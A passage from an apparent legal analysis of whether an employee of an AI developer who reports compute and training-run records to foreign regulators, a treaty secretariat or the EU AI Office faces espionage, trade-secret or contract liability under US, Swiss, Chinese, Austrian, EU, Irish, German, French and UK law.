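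The timing problem in *Ding* would help the employee only a little. If the employee copied the records to keep them safe and decided a month later to send them abroad, prosecutors would struggle to show that the copying was espionage. But section 1831 also prohibits communicating a secret, and by then the employee would know who would read it. Chhabria found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and defence lawyers Adams and Brown concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A careful report to a regulator leaves less room for that argument.

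### Where a public-interest motive counts

A good motive is not a defence to either crime. Criminal law generally separates what a person intended to do from their reason for doing it. An employee who intends a foreign regulator to benefit from the records has the intent that section 1831 requires, even if the reason is to prevent a catastrophe. Evidence of motive can still help to show that the employee had no economic purpose, and it may persuade a jury that the employee was thinking of the public and not of any government.

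The general defence of necessity is unlikely to protect an employee who discloses trade secrets abroad. It requires, among other things, that the defendant had no reasonable lawful alternative, and prosecutors would point out that the employee could have reported to an American official and been immune from liability. The defence would be more plausible if the employee had already made such a report and the government had ignored it while an immediate danger remained, but courts rarely accept a necessity defence.

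Motive probably matters most when prosecutors decide whether to charge. Justice Department policy requires senior approval in Washington for charges under section 1831 and tells prosecutors to weigh factors such as whether a foreign government was involved, the owner's economic loss and whether a civil suit would be an adequate remedy. Most of those factors would weigh against prosecuting someone for a confidential report to a friendly regulator that left the company's competitive advantage intact. There appears to be no reported prosecution of a whistleblower under section 1831.

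This protection depends on who is in office and which country received the records. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, sending records to a recipient in Beijing could lead to a charge that sending the same records to Dublin would not, although the statute makes no distinction between them.

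Prosecutors also have reasons for caution. In July 2026, five weeks before the Ding acquittal, they dropped their 15-year-old case against the Pangang companies and gave up the right to bring it again. Sidley commented that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result over foreign trade-secret theft. But an employee who is eventually acquitted will still have spent years under indictment.

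A case at OpenAI suggests that insiders at AI companies are nevertheless a priority. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an engineer there over a recording device found behind a television in an executive conference room. The charge is using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison and is not a trade-secret offence. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that, as of 14 October, prosecutors had alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government. No plea had been reported, and the engineer is presumed innocent.

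Even so, the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted with the case, and the US attorney called it a matter of national security. The same section had supplied a lawyer for the Ding prosecution. If an employee secretly sends compute records abroad, investigators will probably first consider whether it was spying, whatever they conclude later.

At sentencing, a judge can openly consider the employee's motive and history and the harm done. The federal guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, base the recommended sentence for trade-secret crimes largely on financial loss. Ding's lawyers argued for a range of zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex (2026). A whistleblower could make the same argument with more justification. However, since 2013 the guidelines have also recommended a longer sentence when the defendant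 knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government. Even if the owner lost nothing, that rule sets a minimum offence level, which corresponds to 15 to 21 months for a first offender before other adjustments.

### Foreign-recipient offences in Switzerland, China and Austria

Switzerland, China and Austria also have a special offence for sending business secrets abroad. Their offences depend on where the secret goes, whereas the American one depends on a benefit to a foreign state.

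Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who makes a manufacturing or business secret available to a foreign official body, a foreign organisation, a foreign private enterprise or their agents, or who tries to find out a secret for that purpose. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and serious cases carry a minimum of one year. Prosecutors need not show that the recipient benefited or that the owner lost anything. Swiss courts have convicted employees who gave evidence of wrongdoing to foreign authorities. A treaty secretariat could count as a "foreign organisation". But the offence protects Swiss economic interests, so records of a purely American training run would probably fall outside it, even if the employee handed them over in Geneva.

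Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide commercial secrets for institutions, organisations or individuals outside the country. The sentence is up to five years, or at least five if the circumstances are serious. The ordinary trade-secret offence applies only in serious circumstances, so sending a secret abroad both lowers the threshold for a crime and raises the penalty. A treaty secretariat outside China is clearly an "organisation" under this wording. If China joined a compute treaty, an employee of a Chinese developer who reported a breach to the secretariat would have to argue that they had not provided the secrets illegally. That argument would be much easier if Chinese law expressly authorised such reports.

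The first part of Section 124 of the Austrian Criminal Code applies to someone who spies out a business secret intending that others will exploit or use it abroad. The second part applies to someone who has a duty to keep the secret but discloses it for use or exploitation there. The second part better fits the Dublin colleague, who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and might travel to a secretariat in Vienna. The colleague could argue that inspection by officials in Vienna is not use "abroad" from Austria's point of view, but that argument would be weaker if the colleague knew that the secretariat would forward the records to other member states.

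## Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive and its national versions

The Dublin colleague has a better chance of protection than the employee in San Francisco. If the company sues in Ireland and Irish law governs the claim, Article 5 can cover a disclosure to the US Department of Commerce, another foreign government or the treaty secretariat, because it does not restrict who may receive the records. The colleague would have to convince a judge that the records revealed misconduct and that the colleague disclosed them to protect the public.

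### The four exceptions

Member states must write the rules of the EU Trade Secrets Directive into their own law, so an employee sued by a private company relies on the national version of Article 5, which the judge must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. Under Article 1, states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but they must still comply with Article 5. Governments agreed early in the negotiations that any stronger national protection should respect certain safeguards, particularly the defendant's rights, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

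If any of the four exceptions applies, the court must dismiss the company's application for remedies under the directive, which include damages, injunctions and orders to hand back documents. Article 5 covers acquiring and using a secret as well as disclosing it, whereas the US immunity mentions only disclosure. A colleague who copied the run logs before reporting could therefore rely on Article 5 for both the copying and the reporting.

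Exception (a) protects freedom of expression and information, and exception (b) protects people who reveal wrongdoing. Exception (c) lets workers disclose secrets to their representatives if the representatives need them for their lawful functions. It might allow the colleague to show the compute records to a trade union official, but the official would need a separate exception to send them to a foreign government.

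Exception (d) covers disclosures that protect a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law. An interest that only American law recognises would not be enough. But if the EU joined the compute treaty, the treaty would become part of EU law, and the colleague could argue that checking compliance with it was a recognised interest.

The Court of Cassation applied France's version of exception (d) in June 2024, in a dispute between the pizza chains Speed Rabbit and Domino's. Speed Rabbit had used an internal Domino's guide as evidence of unfair competition, and a lower court had ordered it to pay damages for doing so. The Court of Cassation overturned that order because the lower court had not asked whether the guide was indispensable as proof and whether using it was proportionate. Under that test, the three figures that give the size of the training run would probably qualify, but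 the architecture files would not.

### The dispute over the public-interest condition

Exception (b) covers a disclosure "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if the person acted to protect "the general public interest". The European Commission's November 2013 proposal was narrower. It covered only misconduct by the company bringing the claim, and required that the disclosure be necessary to reveal the misconduct and that the person acted in the public interest.

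The Commission's public consultation on trade-secret protection drew 386 replies, mostly from individual citizens and businesses. According to the Council of the European Union, three in four citizens thought existing protection was excessive, while a significant majority of companies thought it was weak. Journalists and campaigners later objected that whistleblowers would have to prove their good intentions in court. The European Parliament approved the directive by 503 votes to 131 in April 2016, less than two weeks after the first reports on the Panama Papers.

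The final text no longer requires the disclosure to be necessary or specifies whose misconduct it must reveal. But it kept a condition about the person's purpose, which critics of the law had wanted to remove or weaken. The main argument for the condition is that without it, an employee could threaten to reveal a secret to get more severance pay, or leak it out of revenge, and then claim protection because the documents happened to show wrongdoing.

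Recital 20, in the preamble, makes Article 5's purpose condition harder to interpret. According to the recital, the directive's remedies should not restrict whistleblowing, and protection should not extend to cases where disclosure "serves the public interest" by revealing directly relevant misconduct. That wording concerns the disclosure's effect, whereas Article 5 concerns the person's purpose. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but cannot override its articles, so a judge could not replace the purpose test with the recital's, but could cite the recital to justify looking mainly at what the disclosure achieved or was likely to achieve.

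Recital 20 also leaves courts free to refuse a remedy against someone who was mistaken but had every reason to believe in good faith that their conduct met the directive's conditions. Suppose the company proves that the 50,000 chips were used for several separate runs, none of which exceeded the limit. The colleague would then have revealed no misconduct. If the records had clearly pointed to a single run, the colleague could still ask the judge to apply the recital, but the judge would not have to agree.

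### Whether helping a foreign government serves the general public interest

Exception (b) does not limit who may receive a disclosure, whereas exception (c) covers only disclosures to workers' representatives. Because the drafters could have included a similar limit in (b), its absence is strong evidence that a disclosure to a foreign government or treaty body can qualify under (b).

The company's best reply is that a foreign government's interest is not the general public interest. If the colleague gives the records to a foreign ministry to strengthen that country's position in trade talks, the disclosure serves one state and may harm Ireland. The directive is also an EU internal market measure, so a court could read the examples of the public interest in its preamble (public safety, consumer protection, public health and the environment) as referring to people in the EU.

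This argument works against some recipients but not against foreign governments as a group. Public safety is still a public interest when the authority protecting it is American. In the running case, the US Department of Commerce may be the authority best able to act against a developer in San Francisco, so a court that refused to protect a report to it could exclude the most useful recipient. A compute limit is also meant to protect people in every country, including Ireland.

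The word "general" does not necessarily exclude anyone either. *Das Geschäftsgeheimnisgesetz* (Brockhaus 2020), a study of the German version, considers it redundant because lawyers mostly use "general interest" and "public interest" as synonyms. The company could not rely on that word alone and would need to show that the colleague was pursuing a particular state's interest instead of the public's.

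The purpose test also treats knowledge differently from the American offence of economic espionage. Exception (b) protects the colleague even if they know that a foreign government will benefit, as long as their purpose was to protect the public. This need not be their only purpose, whereas the US immunity includes the word "solely". A colleague who also resented the company might therefore qualify, although a judge would probably ask which purpose mattered more.

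The recipient's identity is still evidence of purpose. It is easy to explain reporting to a regulator that can investigate the run, but hard to explain sending the same file to an intelligence service. The treaty secretariat is a better recipient than most foreign ministries because it checks compliance for all the member states and has no AI industry of its own to favour. If the secretariat forwards everything to its members, the company will argue that the colleague has in effect given the file to several foreign governments. The colleague could answer that the members had agreed to this exchange to enforce the limit.

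Article 5 does not require the recipient to keep the records secret. A confidential report to an official with a duty of secrecy would still support the colleague's account of their purpose, while an unprotected upload would weaken it.

### Necessity and proportionality

Lawyers disagree about whether a disclosure that meets the conditions of exception (b) must also be proportionate. If it must, a judge could decide that the colleague revealed real misconduct for a good reason but should have gone to an Irish authority first or handed over fewer documents.

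The drafting history counts against such a requirement. The Commission proposed a necessity condition for exception (b), but the final text omits it, while exception (c) still applies only if the disclosure was "necessary" for the representatives' work. Article 7 of the directive requires courts to apply the directive's measures and remedies proportionately, but if Article 5 requires the court to dismiss the application, there is no remedy for that rule to govern.

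The argument in favour relies mainly on recital 21, under which courts should be able to weigh the interests of the parties and of third parties. Brockhaus described how this disagreement developed in Germany. Some lawyers wanted to keep the labour courts' approach, under which employees generally have to raise a problem inside the company before reporting it elsewhere. Others welcomed the new law because employees no longer had to predict how a court would balance the interests. Brockhaus sided with the second group, arguing that the legislature had already balanced the interests when it wrote the whistleblower exception, and that courts should apply stricter conditions only to some disclosures to the public.

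That is the better reading of the text, but it does not protect indiscriminate copying. A document is covered only if disclosing it helps to reveal misconduct, and recital 20 refers to misconduct that is "directly relevant". Brockhaus gave the example of an employee who reports that a carmaker has fitted illegal devices to its engines to cheat emissions tests. To prove this, the employee will probably also have to reveal some lawful details of the engine's design.

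Run logs are similar, because they may contain lawful training settings alongside the entries that prove how long the run lasted. The colleague could defend disclosing those settings if there was no practical way to separate them from the proof. Disclosing the architecture files, which are not needed for the proof, would be much harder to defend.

### Whether breaking a treaty limit is misconduct

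If Irish law made the compute limit binding on the company and covered the run, exceeding it would be "illegal activity". The case is harder if the treaty binds only states. Under Ireland's constitution, an international agreement becomes part of domestic law only if the Irish parliament decides it should. Without legislation, the company could argue that it did nothing wrong and that the colleague merely disagrees with a lawful business decision.

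The words "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" must cover something beyond illegal activity, or they would be unnecessary. According to Brockhaus, the German government's explanation of its law extended misconduct to unethical behaviour that does not necessarily break any rule. Its examples included business activities abroad that may be lawful there but are regarded as wrong by people in Germany, such as child labour or production that harms health or the environment. By the same reasoning, a European court could treat a training run in California as misconduct even if no American law prohibited it.

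However, there is much wider agreement that child labour is wrong than that a training run of 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations is. Several German lawyers have criticised the word "misconduct" as too vague, and Brockhaus warned that the outcome may depend on whether a particular judge finds a business practice unethical. A treaty would help because it would show that governments had agreed on a limit and considered it important for safety. The colleague's case would be strongest if the company knew about the limit and hid the run from the authorities, and weaker if the company had openly argued that the limit did not apply to it.

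The colleague could also argue that a state committed the misconduct, because exception (b) is no longer limited to wrongdoing by the company that brings the claim. If American officials had known about the run and concealed it from the secretariat, the records might reveal the government's wrongdoing even if the company had broken no rule. The company could still dispute whether failing to report under the treaty counts as misconduct, but it could not defeat this argument by showing that it had acted lawfully itself.

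### Four national versions

The national laws use different tests for the public interest.

| Country | Where the rule is | What the person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Section 5 of the Trade Secrets Act | The disclosure was suited to protecting the general public interest |
| France | Article L.151-8 of the Commercial Code | The person aimed to protect the general interest and acted in good faith |
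| Ireland | Trade secrets regulations of 2018 | The person acted to protect the general public interest |
| United Kingdom | Common law | The public interest in disclosure outweighs the duty of confidence |

#### Germany

The German government's first draft required the person to have intended to protect the public interest. Critics told parliament that courts should not examine people's attitudes, and that the draft rested on a poor translation. The English text of the directive uses "purpose", which is closer to the German *Zweck* than to *Absicht* (intention). Brockhaus noted that the French text better supports a test of the person's state of mind.

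Germany's Trade Secrets Act (*Gesetz zum Schutz von Geschäftsgeheimnissen*, 2019) requires only that the disclosure be suited to protecting the general public interest, so an employee who reports real misconduct out of revenge can qualify. Brockhaus considered this compatible with the directive, partly because recital 20 does not require a particular motive. A company could argue that Article 5 itself refers to the person's purpose, and that Germany therefore protects trade secrets less than the directive requires.

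Under the German test, it matters what a foreign recipient can do with the records. A secretariat that can question the company or alert the member states is suited to protecting the public. A ministry with no power over the developer is less suited, even if the employee is sincere. Unlike a test of motive, this test gives the employee something to check in advance, namely the recipient's powers.

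German law has two other features that favour employees. The Act protects information only if its holder has a legitimate interest in keeping it secret, so an employee can argue that evidence of an illegal run was never a trade secret. Brockhaus agreed with that argument, but other lawyers do not. Ansgar Ohly called the added condition either superfluous or contrary to the directive. Brockhaus also concluded that a company suing under the Act must prove that the employee had no legitimate interest in disclosing the secret. If he is right, the German rule works less like a defence than Article 5 appears to.

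#### France

The French version protects a person who reveals illegal activity or misconduct "in good faith", a condition absent from exception (b). For whistleblowers, the directive mentions good faith only in recital 20, where it helps people who were mistaken. A French employee could argue that France has narrowed Article 5, which the directive does not allow.

In practice, the good-faith condition may exclude few people whom the other requirements don't already exclude. Someone who knows that an accusation is false reveals no misconduct, and someone who uses the records to extract money from the company is not trying to protect the general interest. Good faith would matter most for an employee who reported a real breach but misled the recipient about how serious it was.

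#### Ireland

Ireland's 2018 regulations follow the directive's wording closely, so the arguments about purpose, proportionality and misconduct could all be raised in a case against the Dublin colleague. There appears to be no reported Irish decision on the exception.

The regulations also changed Ireland's general whistleblowing law, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014. Under that Act, a worker's motivation had been irrelevant, but the regulations required a worker who disclosed a trade secret to have acted to protect the general public interest. An amending Act of 2022 appears to have removed this condition from the whistleblowing law, but not from the trade secrets regulations. A worker whose disclosure fits the whistleblowing law may therefore no longer need to have acted for that purpose, while a worker who relies only on the trade secrets regulations still does.

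In an older Irish case, *National Irish Bank v RTÉ* (1998), the Supreme Court also relied on the public interest when it refused to stop Ireland's public broadcaster from reporting on investments that the bank's customers had allegedly used to evade tax. The majority held that the public interest in revealing serious wrongdoing outweighed the bank's duty of confidence. The case involved a broadcaster rather than an employee or a foreign authority, but the principle could help the colleague if the company sued for breach of confidence outside the regulations.

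#### United Kingdom

The UK's 2018 regulations, made while the country was still a member state, do not reproduce Article 5. The government considered that the courts already protected disclosures in the public interest. Judges ask whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in keeping the confidence, so proportionality is part of the test.

The recipient matters more in English law than in the directive. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), a former sales manager had given a newspaper documents that allegedly showed price-fixing in the laundry business. The Court of Appeal allowed his defence to go to trial. Lord Denning said that people should disclose misconduct to someone with a proper interest in receiving the information, which could sometimes be the press. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the same court let a newspaper publish internal documents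 that cast doubt on a breathalyser's accuracy, without requiring proof of misconduct by the manufacturer. An employee could cite that decision to defend revealing a dangerous but lawful training run.

Courts have been more willing to protect reports to regulators. In *Re a Company's Application* (1989), a former employee of a financial advisory firm threatened to report it to its regulator and the tax authority. The High Court refused to prohibit either report, even though the firm alleged that he was trying to blackmail it. The judge thought the authorities could decide whether his allegations had any substance.

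*Pharaon v Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1998) supports disclosure across borders. The High Court held that the public interest in uncovering fraud could outweigh a bank's duty of confidence even when the documents were for a private lawsuit in the United States. It limited the disclosure to what was reasonably necessary for that purpose. An employee in London could argue that a foreign regulator or treaty secretariat has at least as good a claim as a private litigant to evidence of a breach it is responsible for investigating.

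### Contract, criminal law and national security

A company that expects to lose under Article 5 may sue for breach of the nondisclosure agreement instead. Recital 39 supports such a claim, since it provides that the directive should not affect contract law. But the directive treats breach of a confidentiality agreement as a form of unlawful disclosure of a trade secret, and Article 1 allows stronger national protection only if it complies with Article 5. If a company could recover the same damages for the same disclosure by calling it a breach of contract, the exception would achieve little.

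Recital 12 supports the same conclusion, since it provides that agreements with trade unions may not restrict the directive's exceptions. It would be odd if an employer could impose on one employee a restriction that it could not negotiate with a union. The employee therefore has the better argument when the information is a trade secret, but the directive does not apply to other information. A chip count that outsiders could have estimated might not be a trade secret, in which case the Dublin colleague could not use Article 5 as a defence to a contract claim and would have to rely on the public-interest principle in *National Irish Bank*.

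Each state decides whether the exception also applies in criminal cases. The Commission considered harmonising criminal penalties too when it prepared the directive, but chose to cover only civil law. The Council of the European Union recorded that governments did not want the directive interfering with their powers over criminal law. Ireland has no specific offence of stealing trade secrets, although dishonestly using a computer to cause someone a loss can be a crime there.

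Germany does have such an offence. Under the Bundestag's Act, an employee who discloses a secret for the benefit of a third party, or to harm the owner, can go to prison for up to three years, or up to five if the employee knows that someone will use the secret abroad. However, the offence requires a breach of the Act's civil prohibitions, and a disclosure that section 5 covers is not a breach. An employee who validly relied on section 5 to report to a foreign regulator would therefore commit no crime under the Act. Brockhaus added that an employee who mistakenly believes facts that would satisfy section 5 lacks the intent needed for a conviction.

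Laws written to protect the state can also apply. A 1968 French law prohibits people in France from giving foreign public authorities economic or technical information that could harm the country's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. The law makes an exception for international agreements, so a compute treaty that allowed employees to report to its secretariat could exempt those reports from the prohibition.

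The UK's National Security Act 2023 created an offence similar to economic espionage in American law. It covers the unauthorised disclosure of a trade secret by someone who acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one, and it carries up to 14 years in prison. The Act has no public-interest defence. An employee in London who intended only to protect the public could deny any intention to benefit a foreign state, but would have to convince a criminal court. The Act defines foreign powers as governments, their agencies and similar bodies. It does not mention international organisations, so a report to an independent treaty secretariat would carry less risk than one to a foreign ministry.

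### The missing case law and the Commission's evaluation

The EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the directive means, does not appear to have interpreted exception (b). No published national decision appears to have applied the exception to disclosures to a foreign government or treaty body. An Irish judge who was unsure could ask the Court of Justice whether the exception requires proportionality, or whether "general public interest" includes people outside the EU, but the colleague would have to wait for the answer with the lawsuit unresolved.

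The Commission could have examined these questions sooner, in the full evaluation of the directive's effects that was due by 9 June 2026. Dubey (2026), a thesis that Stanford Law School published in August, still described the evaluation as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published a report by early December. An earlier report on trade-secret litigation, due from the EU's Intellectual Property Office by June 2021, appeared only in 2023.

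Dubey argued that the directive leaves significant gaps in legal certainty for companies that work across borders, because states can go beyond its minimum rules, their court procedures differ and it is unsettled which country's law applies. Employees face the same uncertainty with far less money to spend on lawyers. The same report to a treaty secretariat could lead German courts to examine the secretariat's powers, French courts the employee's good faith and Irish courts the employee's purpose.

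## EU whistleblower law and freedom of expression as further protection

The Dublin colleague may also have more predictable protection than Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive offers, but only for reports to certain recipients. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of listed EU law, even if their reports contain trade secrets. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, including reports to the European Commission's AI Office. It almost certainly does not cover a confidential report to the US Department of Commerce or the treaty secretariat. For a report to either of them, the colleague would have to rely on Article 5 or the human right to freedom of expression.

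### How a report makes the disclosure lawful

Under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. Under Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, if someone reports a breach within that directive's scope and meets its conditions, disclosing the trade secrets in the report counts as lawful under Article 3(2).

Someone who qualifies is better protected than someone who relies on Article 5(b), the exception for revealing wrongdoing. Recital 32 makes their motives irrelevant, so a judge does not have to decide whether they acted to protect the public. They incur no liability "of any kind" for the report, which rules out criminal penalties as well as claims for breach of contract. Article 24 prevents employers from using a nondisclosure agreement to remove this protection. Unlike the US immunity and Article 5,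 the directive also prohibits employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing the person for reporting.

The burden of proof is also more favourable to the employee. American courts generally expect the employee to prove the immunity, whereas under recital 97 the company should have to prove that the employee does not meet the directive's conditions. But Article 21(7) itself gives the employee only the right to seek dismissal of the case, so a national court might still ask the employee for some evidence first.

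The protection also covers how the employee obtained the records, unless obtaining them was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. Recital 92 covers employees who copy documents they may lawfully read, or take them off the premises in breach of contract. It also covers, for example, reading a co-worker's emails, as long as this raises only civil, administrative or employment issues.

### The conditions for protection

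The directive protects a report only if it concerns a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, which include product safety, consumer protection, financial services and the security of information systems. A treaty limit on compute is not on the list. If the EU turned the limit into a regulation, that regulation would need a provision applying the directive to breaches of it, as the AI Act has. Member states may also extend the protection to other areas under their own law.

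For now, the colleague would therefore have to connect the training run to a breach of the AI Act, which does not limit the size of a run. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and it requires the model's provider to notify the Commission. The running case involves 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 15 times that threshold. Failing to notify the Commission or giving it a false figure could be a breach.

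The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. If the developer has released the model in the EU without notifying the Commission, the colleague has a good case. If the developer has only kept the model inside the company, the colleague may have no breach of EU law to report, even though the run exceeded the treaty limit.

The directive defines a breach broadly enough to cover some borderline cases. The definition includes conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, such as recording one large training run as several small ones to stay below a threshold. A person may also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one.

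The colleague needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time and fell within the directive's scope. An employee who reasonably but wrongly thought that the AI Act applied to the run would still qualify. It is less clear whether the US immunity covers someone who is mistaken about the law.

The colleague must also have reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Unlike Article 5(b), the Whistleblower Directive states this requirement expressly, and its recital 91 excludes "superfluous information" from protection. The three figures and the scheduling extract would pass this test, but the architecture files would not.

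National security limits all of these protections. The directive does not affect member states' power to protect their essential security interests or their laws on classified information, and the protection from liability is subject to both. Most compute records are only commercially confidential. But if the Irish government had classified the records of a run for a defence customer, an employee who reported them could face prosecution. Classification by the United States alone would not have this effect unless EU or Irish law also required the information to be protected.

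Finally, the colleague must use a permitted channel, which is where a foreign recipient causes difficulty.

### The gap for foreign governments and treaty bodies

| Channel | Who receives the report | Could it be a non-EU government or a treaty body? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting | The employer, or an outside party running its reporting channel | Only if the company had appointed it |
| External reporting | A competent authority | No, because a member state must have designated a national authority |
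| Reporting to the EU | A relevant EU institution, body, office or agency | No, even if the EU has joined the treaty |
| Public disclosure under Article 15 | The public | Probably not, if the report is confidential |

The gap follows from the directive's purpose of improving the enforcement of EU law. The US Department of Commerce does not enforce EU law, and neither would the secretariat. A German authority is foreign to Ireland but may still qualify, because the directive defines a competent authority as "any national authority designated" to receive reports.

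The colleague's best argument relies on public disclosure, which Article 5(6) of the Whistleblower Directive defines as making information available in the public domain. Recital 45's examples include going to the media, elected officials and civil society organisations. None of these is the whole public, so the colleague could argue that telling one outside organisation can be enough to count as public disclosure, and that a treaty secretariat is at least as suitable as a campaign group.

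The company would reply that a confidential report is meant to keep the information out of the public domain. That is the more natural reading, because the recital describes people who make information publicly available, and a recital cannot change the definition in the article.

Even if the colleague won this argument, they would have to meet one of the conditions in Article 15. The first is met if they have already reported to a competent authority or EU institution and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Otherwise, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an external report would risk retaliation, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. The directive's examples of the last situation include an authority colluding with the wrongdoer.

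A colleague who meets one of these conditions may publish the chip count, where the secretariat and every rival developer can read it, but could lose the directive's protection by sending the same figure to the secretariat in confidence, because Article 6 makes protection depend on using a listed channel. A judge might well conclude, though, that permission to tell everyone includes permission to tell one responsible body, which would do less harm to the company's trade secrets.

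The EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question. The *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence* by Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans describes *Himov*, a case in which a national court asked what "no appropriate action" means and whether a person must report both internally and externally. The Court of Justice indicated that the questions were manifestly inadmissible because the national court had supplied too little information.

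Irish law may partly fill the gap. The Protected Disclosures Act, as amended in 2022, has a category for disclosures to recipients it does not list. This category appears to include a confidential report to a foreign body, under conditions similar to those in Article 15. The Act also covers wrongdoing abroad and breaches of foreign law. A colleague who had reported to the AI Office without result might therefore have a defence under Irish law for going to the secretariat, even if the directive did not require one.

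### Whether Article 5 survives a report to the wrong recipient

A disclosure is not unlawful merely because it is made through a channel outside the Whistleblower Directive. Under recital 98, that directive and the Trade Secrets Directive complement each other, and the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive still apply to disclosures "falling outside the scope" of the Whistleblower Directive.

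The company could try to use that wording against the colleague. If the report concerned a breach of the AI Act, its subject would be within the Whistleblower Directive's scope. The company could then argue that the colleague should have followed the directive's rules on channels and cannot avoid them by relying on Article 5(b), which has no such rules.

The colleague has the better answer. A disclosure to a recipient that the Whistleblower Directive does not address is most naturally outside its scope. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive does not make its exceptions depend on the later directive, and a recital cannot add that condition. Article 25 of the Whistleblower Directive also prohibits member states from using that directive as a reason to reduce existing protection in the areas it covers. If a report to the secretariat qualified under Article 5(b) before the Whistleblower Directive,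 it should still qualify now.

### What an authority may do with the trade secrets

Article 16(4) requires member states to ensure that competent authorities do not use or disclose trade secrets they receive in reports beyond what is necessary for "proper follow-up". Follow-up means checking whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. This makes a competent authority a trusted intermediary, like the officials on the US list.

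The same rule limits what the authority can send abroad. An Irish authority might need to show the compute records to the US Department of Commerce to find out whether the run took place as described. That could count as follow-up. The authority would find it harder to justify sending the records to the treaty secretariat so that other governments could respond to a treaty breach, because the report was about a breach of EU law. A treaty that required member states to share such evidence would strengthen the case for sending it, but the authority would still have to reconcile that duty with Article 16(4).

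### Why the AI Office is different

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is an EU institution. Under Article 6(4) of the Whistleblower Directive, someone who reports to a relevant EU institution has the same protection as someone who reports to a competent authority, and does not have to report internally first.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The package delayed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but a marked-up text of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 87.

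Before that date, employees had less protection. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission had explained that the directive would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act and that confidentiality would be the main safeguard until then. Some reports already qualified because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. The date of the report seems to matter more than the date of the training run, because Article 87 applies to "the reporting of infringements". But developers have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance, so a report about one of these models may not yet concern a breach.

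Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) reports that the AI Office launched its own reporting tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can submit a report and supporting documents in any EU language. They can remain anonymous and use a secure inbox to answer questions and track their report. The tool also covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly.

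Anonymity may protect the colleague better than any legal defence, because a company cannot sue someone it cannot identify. But the company may be able to identify the colleague from the records. If only four people in Dublin had access to the run logs, it might work out who sent them without help from the AI Office.

The AI Office can also do more with a report than most recipients can. The Commission alone can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer, request access to the model and its source code, and ask the developer to withdraw the model from the market. It could check the colleague's three figures against the company's records. Article 16(4) refers only to competent authorities, which are national, but Commission officials would still have their own duty of confidentiality.

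None of this gives the AI Office power to enforce a compute treaty. The Office would be the right recipient for evidence that a developer had failed to notify the Commission of a large model, but it might be unable to act if the developer had breached only the treaty limit. An employee in San Francisco could also use the tool, although the US immunity does not list the AI Office as a recipient.

### Freedom of expression under the two European systems

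If no whistleblower rule applies, an employee can still rely on freedom of expression. Article 5(a) of the Trade Secrets Directive covers disclosures made to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Unlike Article 5(b), it can apply even if the disclosure does not reveal misconduct.

The Charter and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty, both protect the right to impart information "regardless of frontiers". This wording makes it difficult to argue that a recipient is excluded simply for being foreign, but it does not guarantee protection for every disclosure abroad.

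Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope under EU law. An Irish judge applying Article 5(a) would therefore probably follow the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention. The Convention also binds the United Kingdom and Switzerland, but not the United States. It applies to criminal prosecutions even if a member state has chosen not to apply Article 5 to them.

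The Strasbourg court set out its approach to whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Mr Guja, head of the press department at the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office, disclosed two letters showing that a senior politician had pressed the office to drop a criminal case against police officers. The office dismissed him, and the court held that the dismissal violated Article 10.

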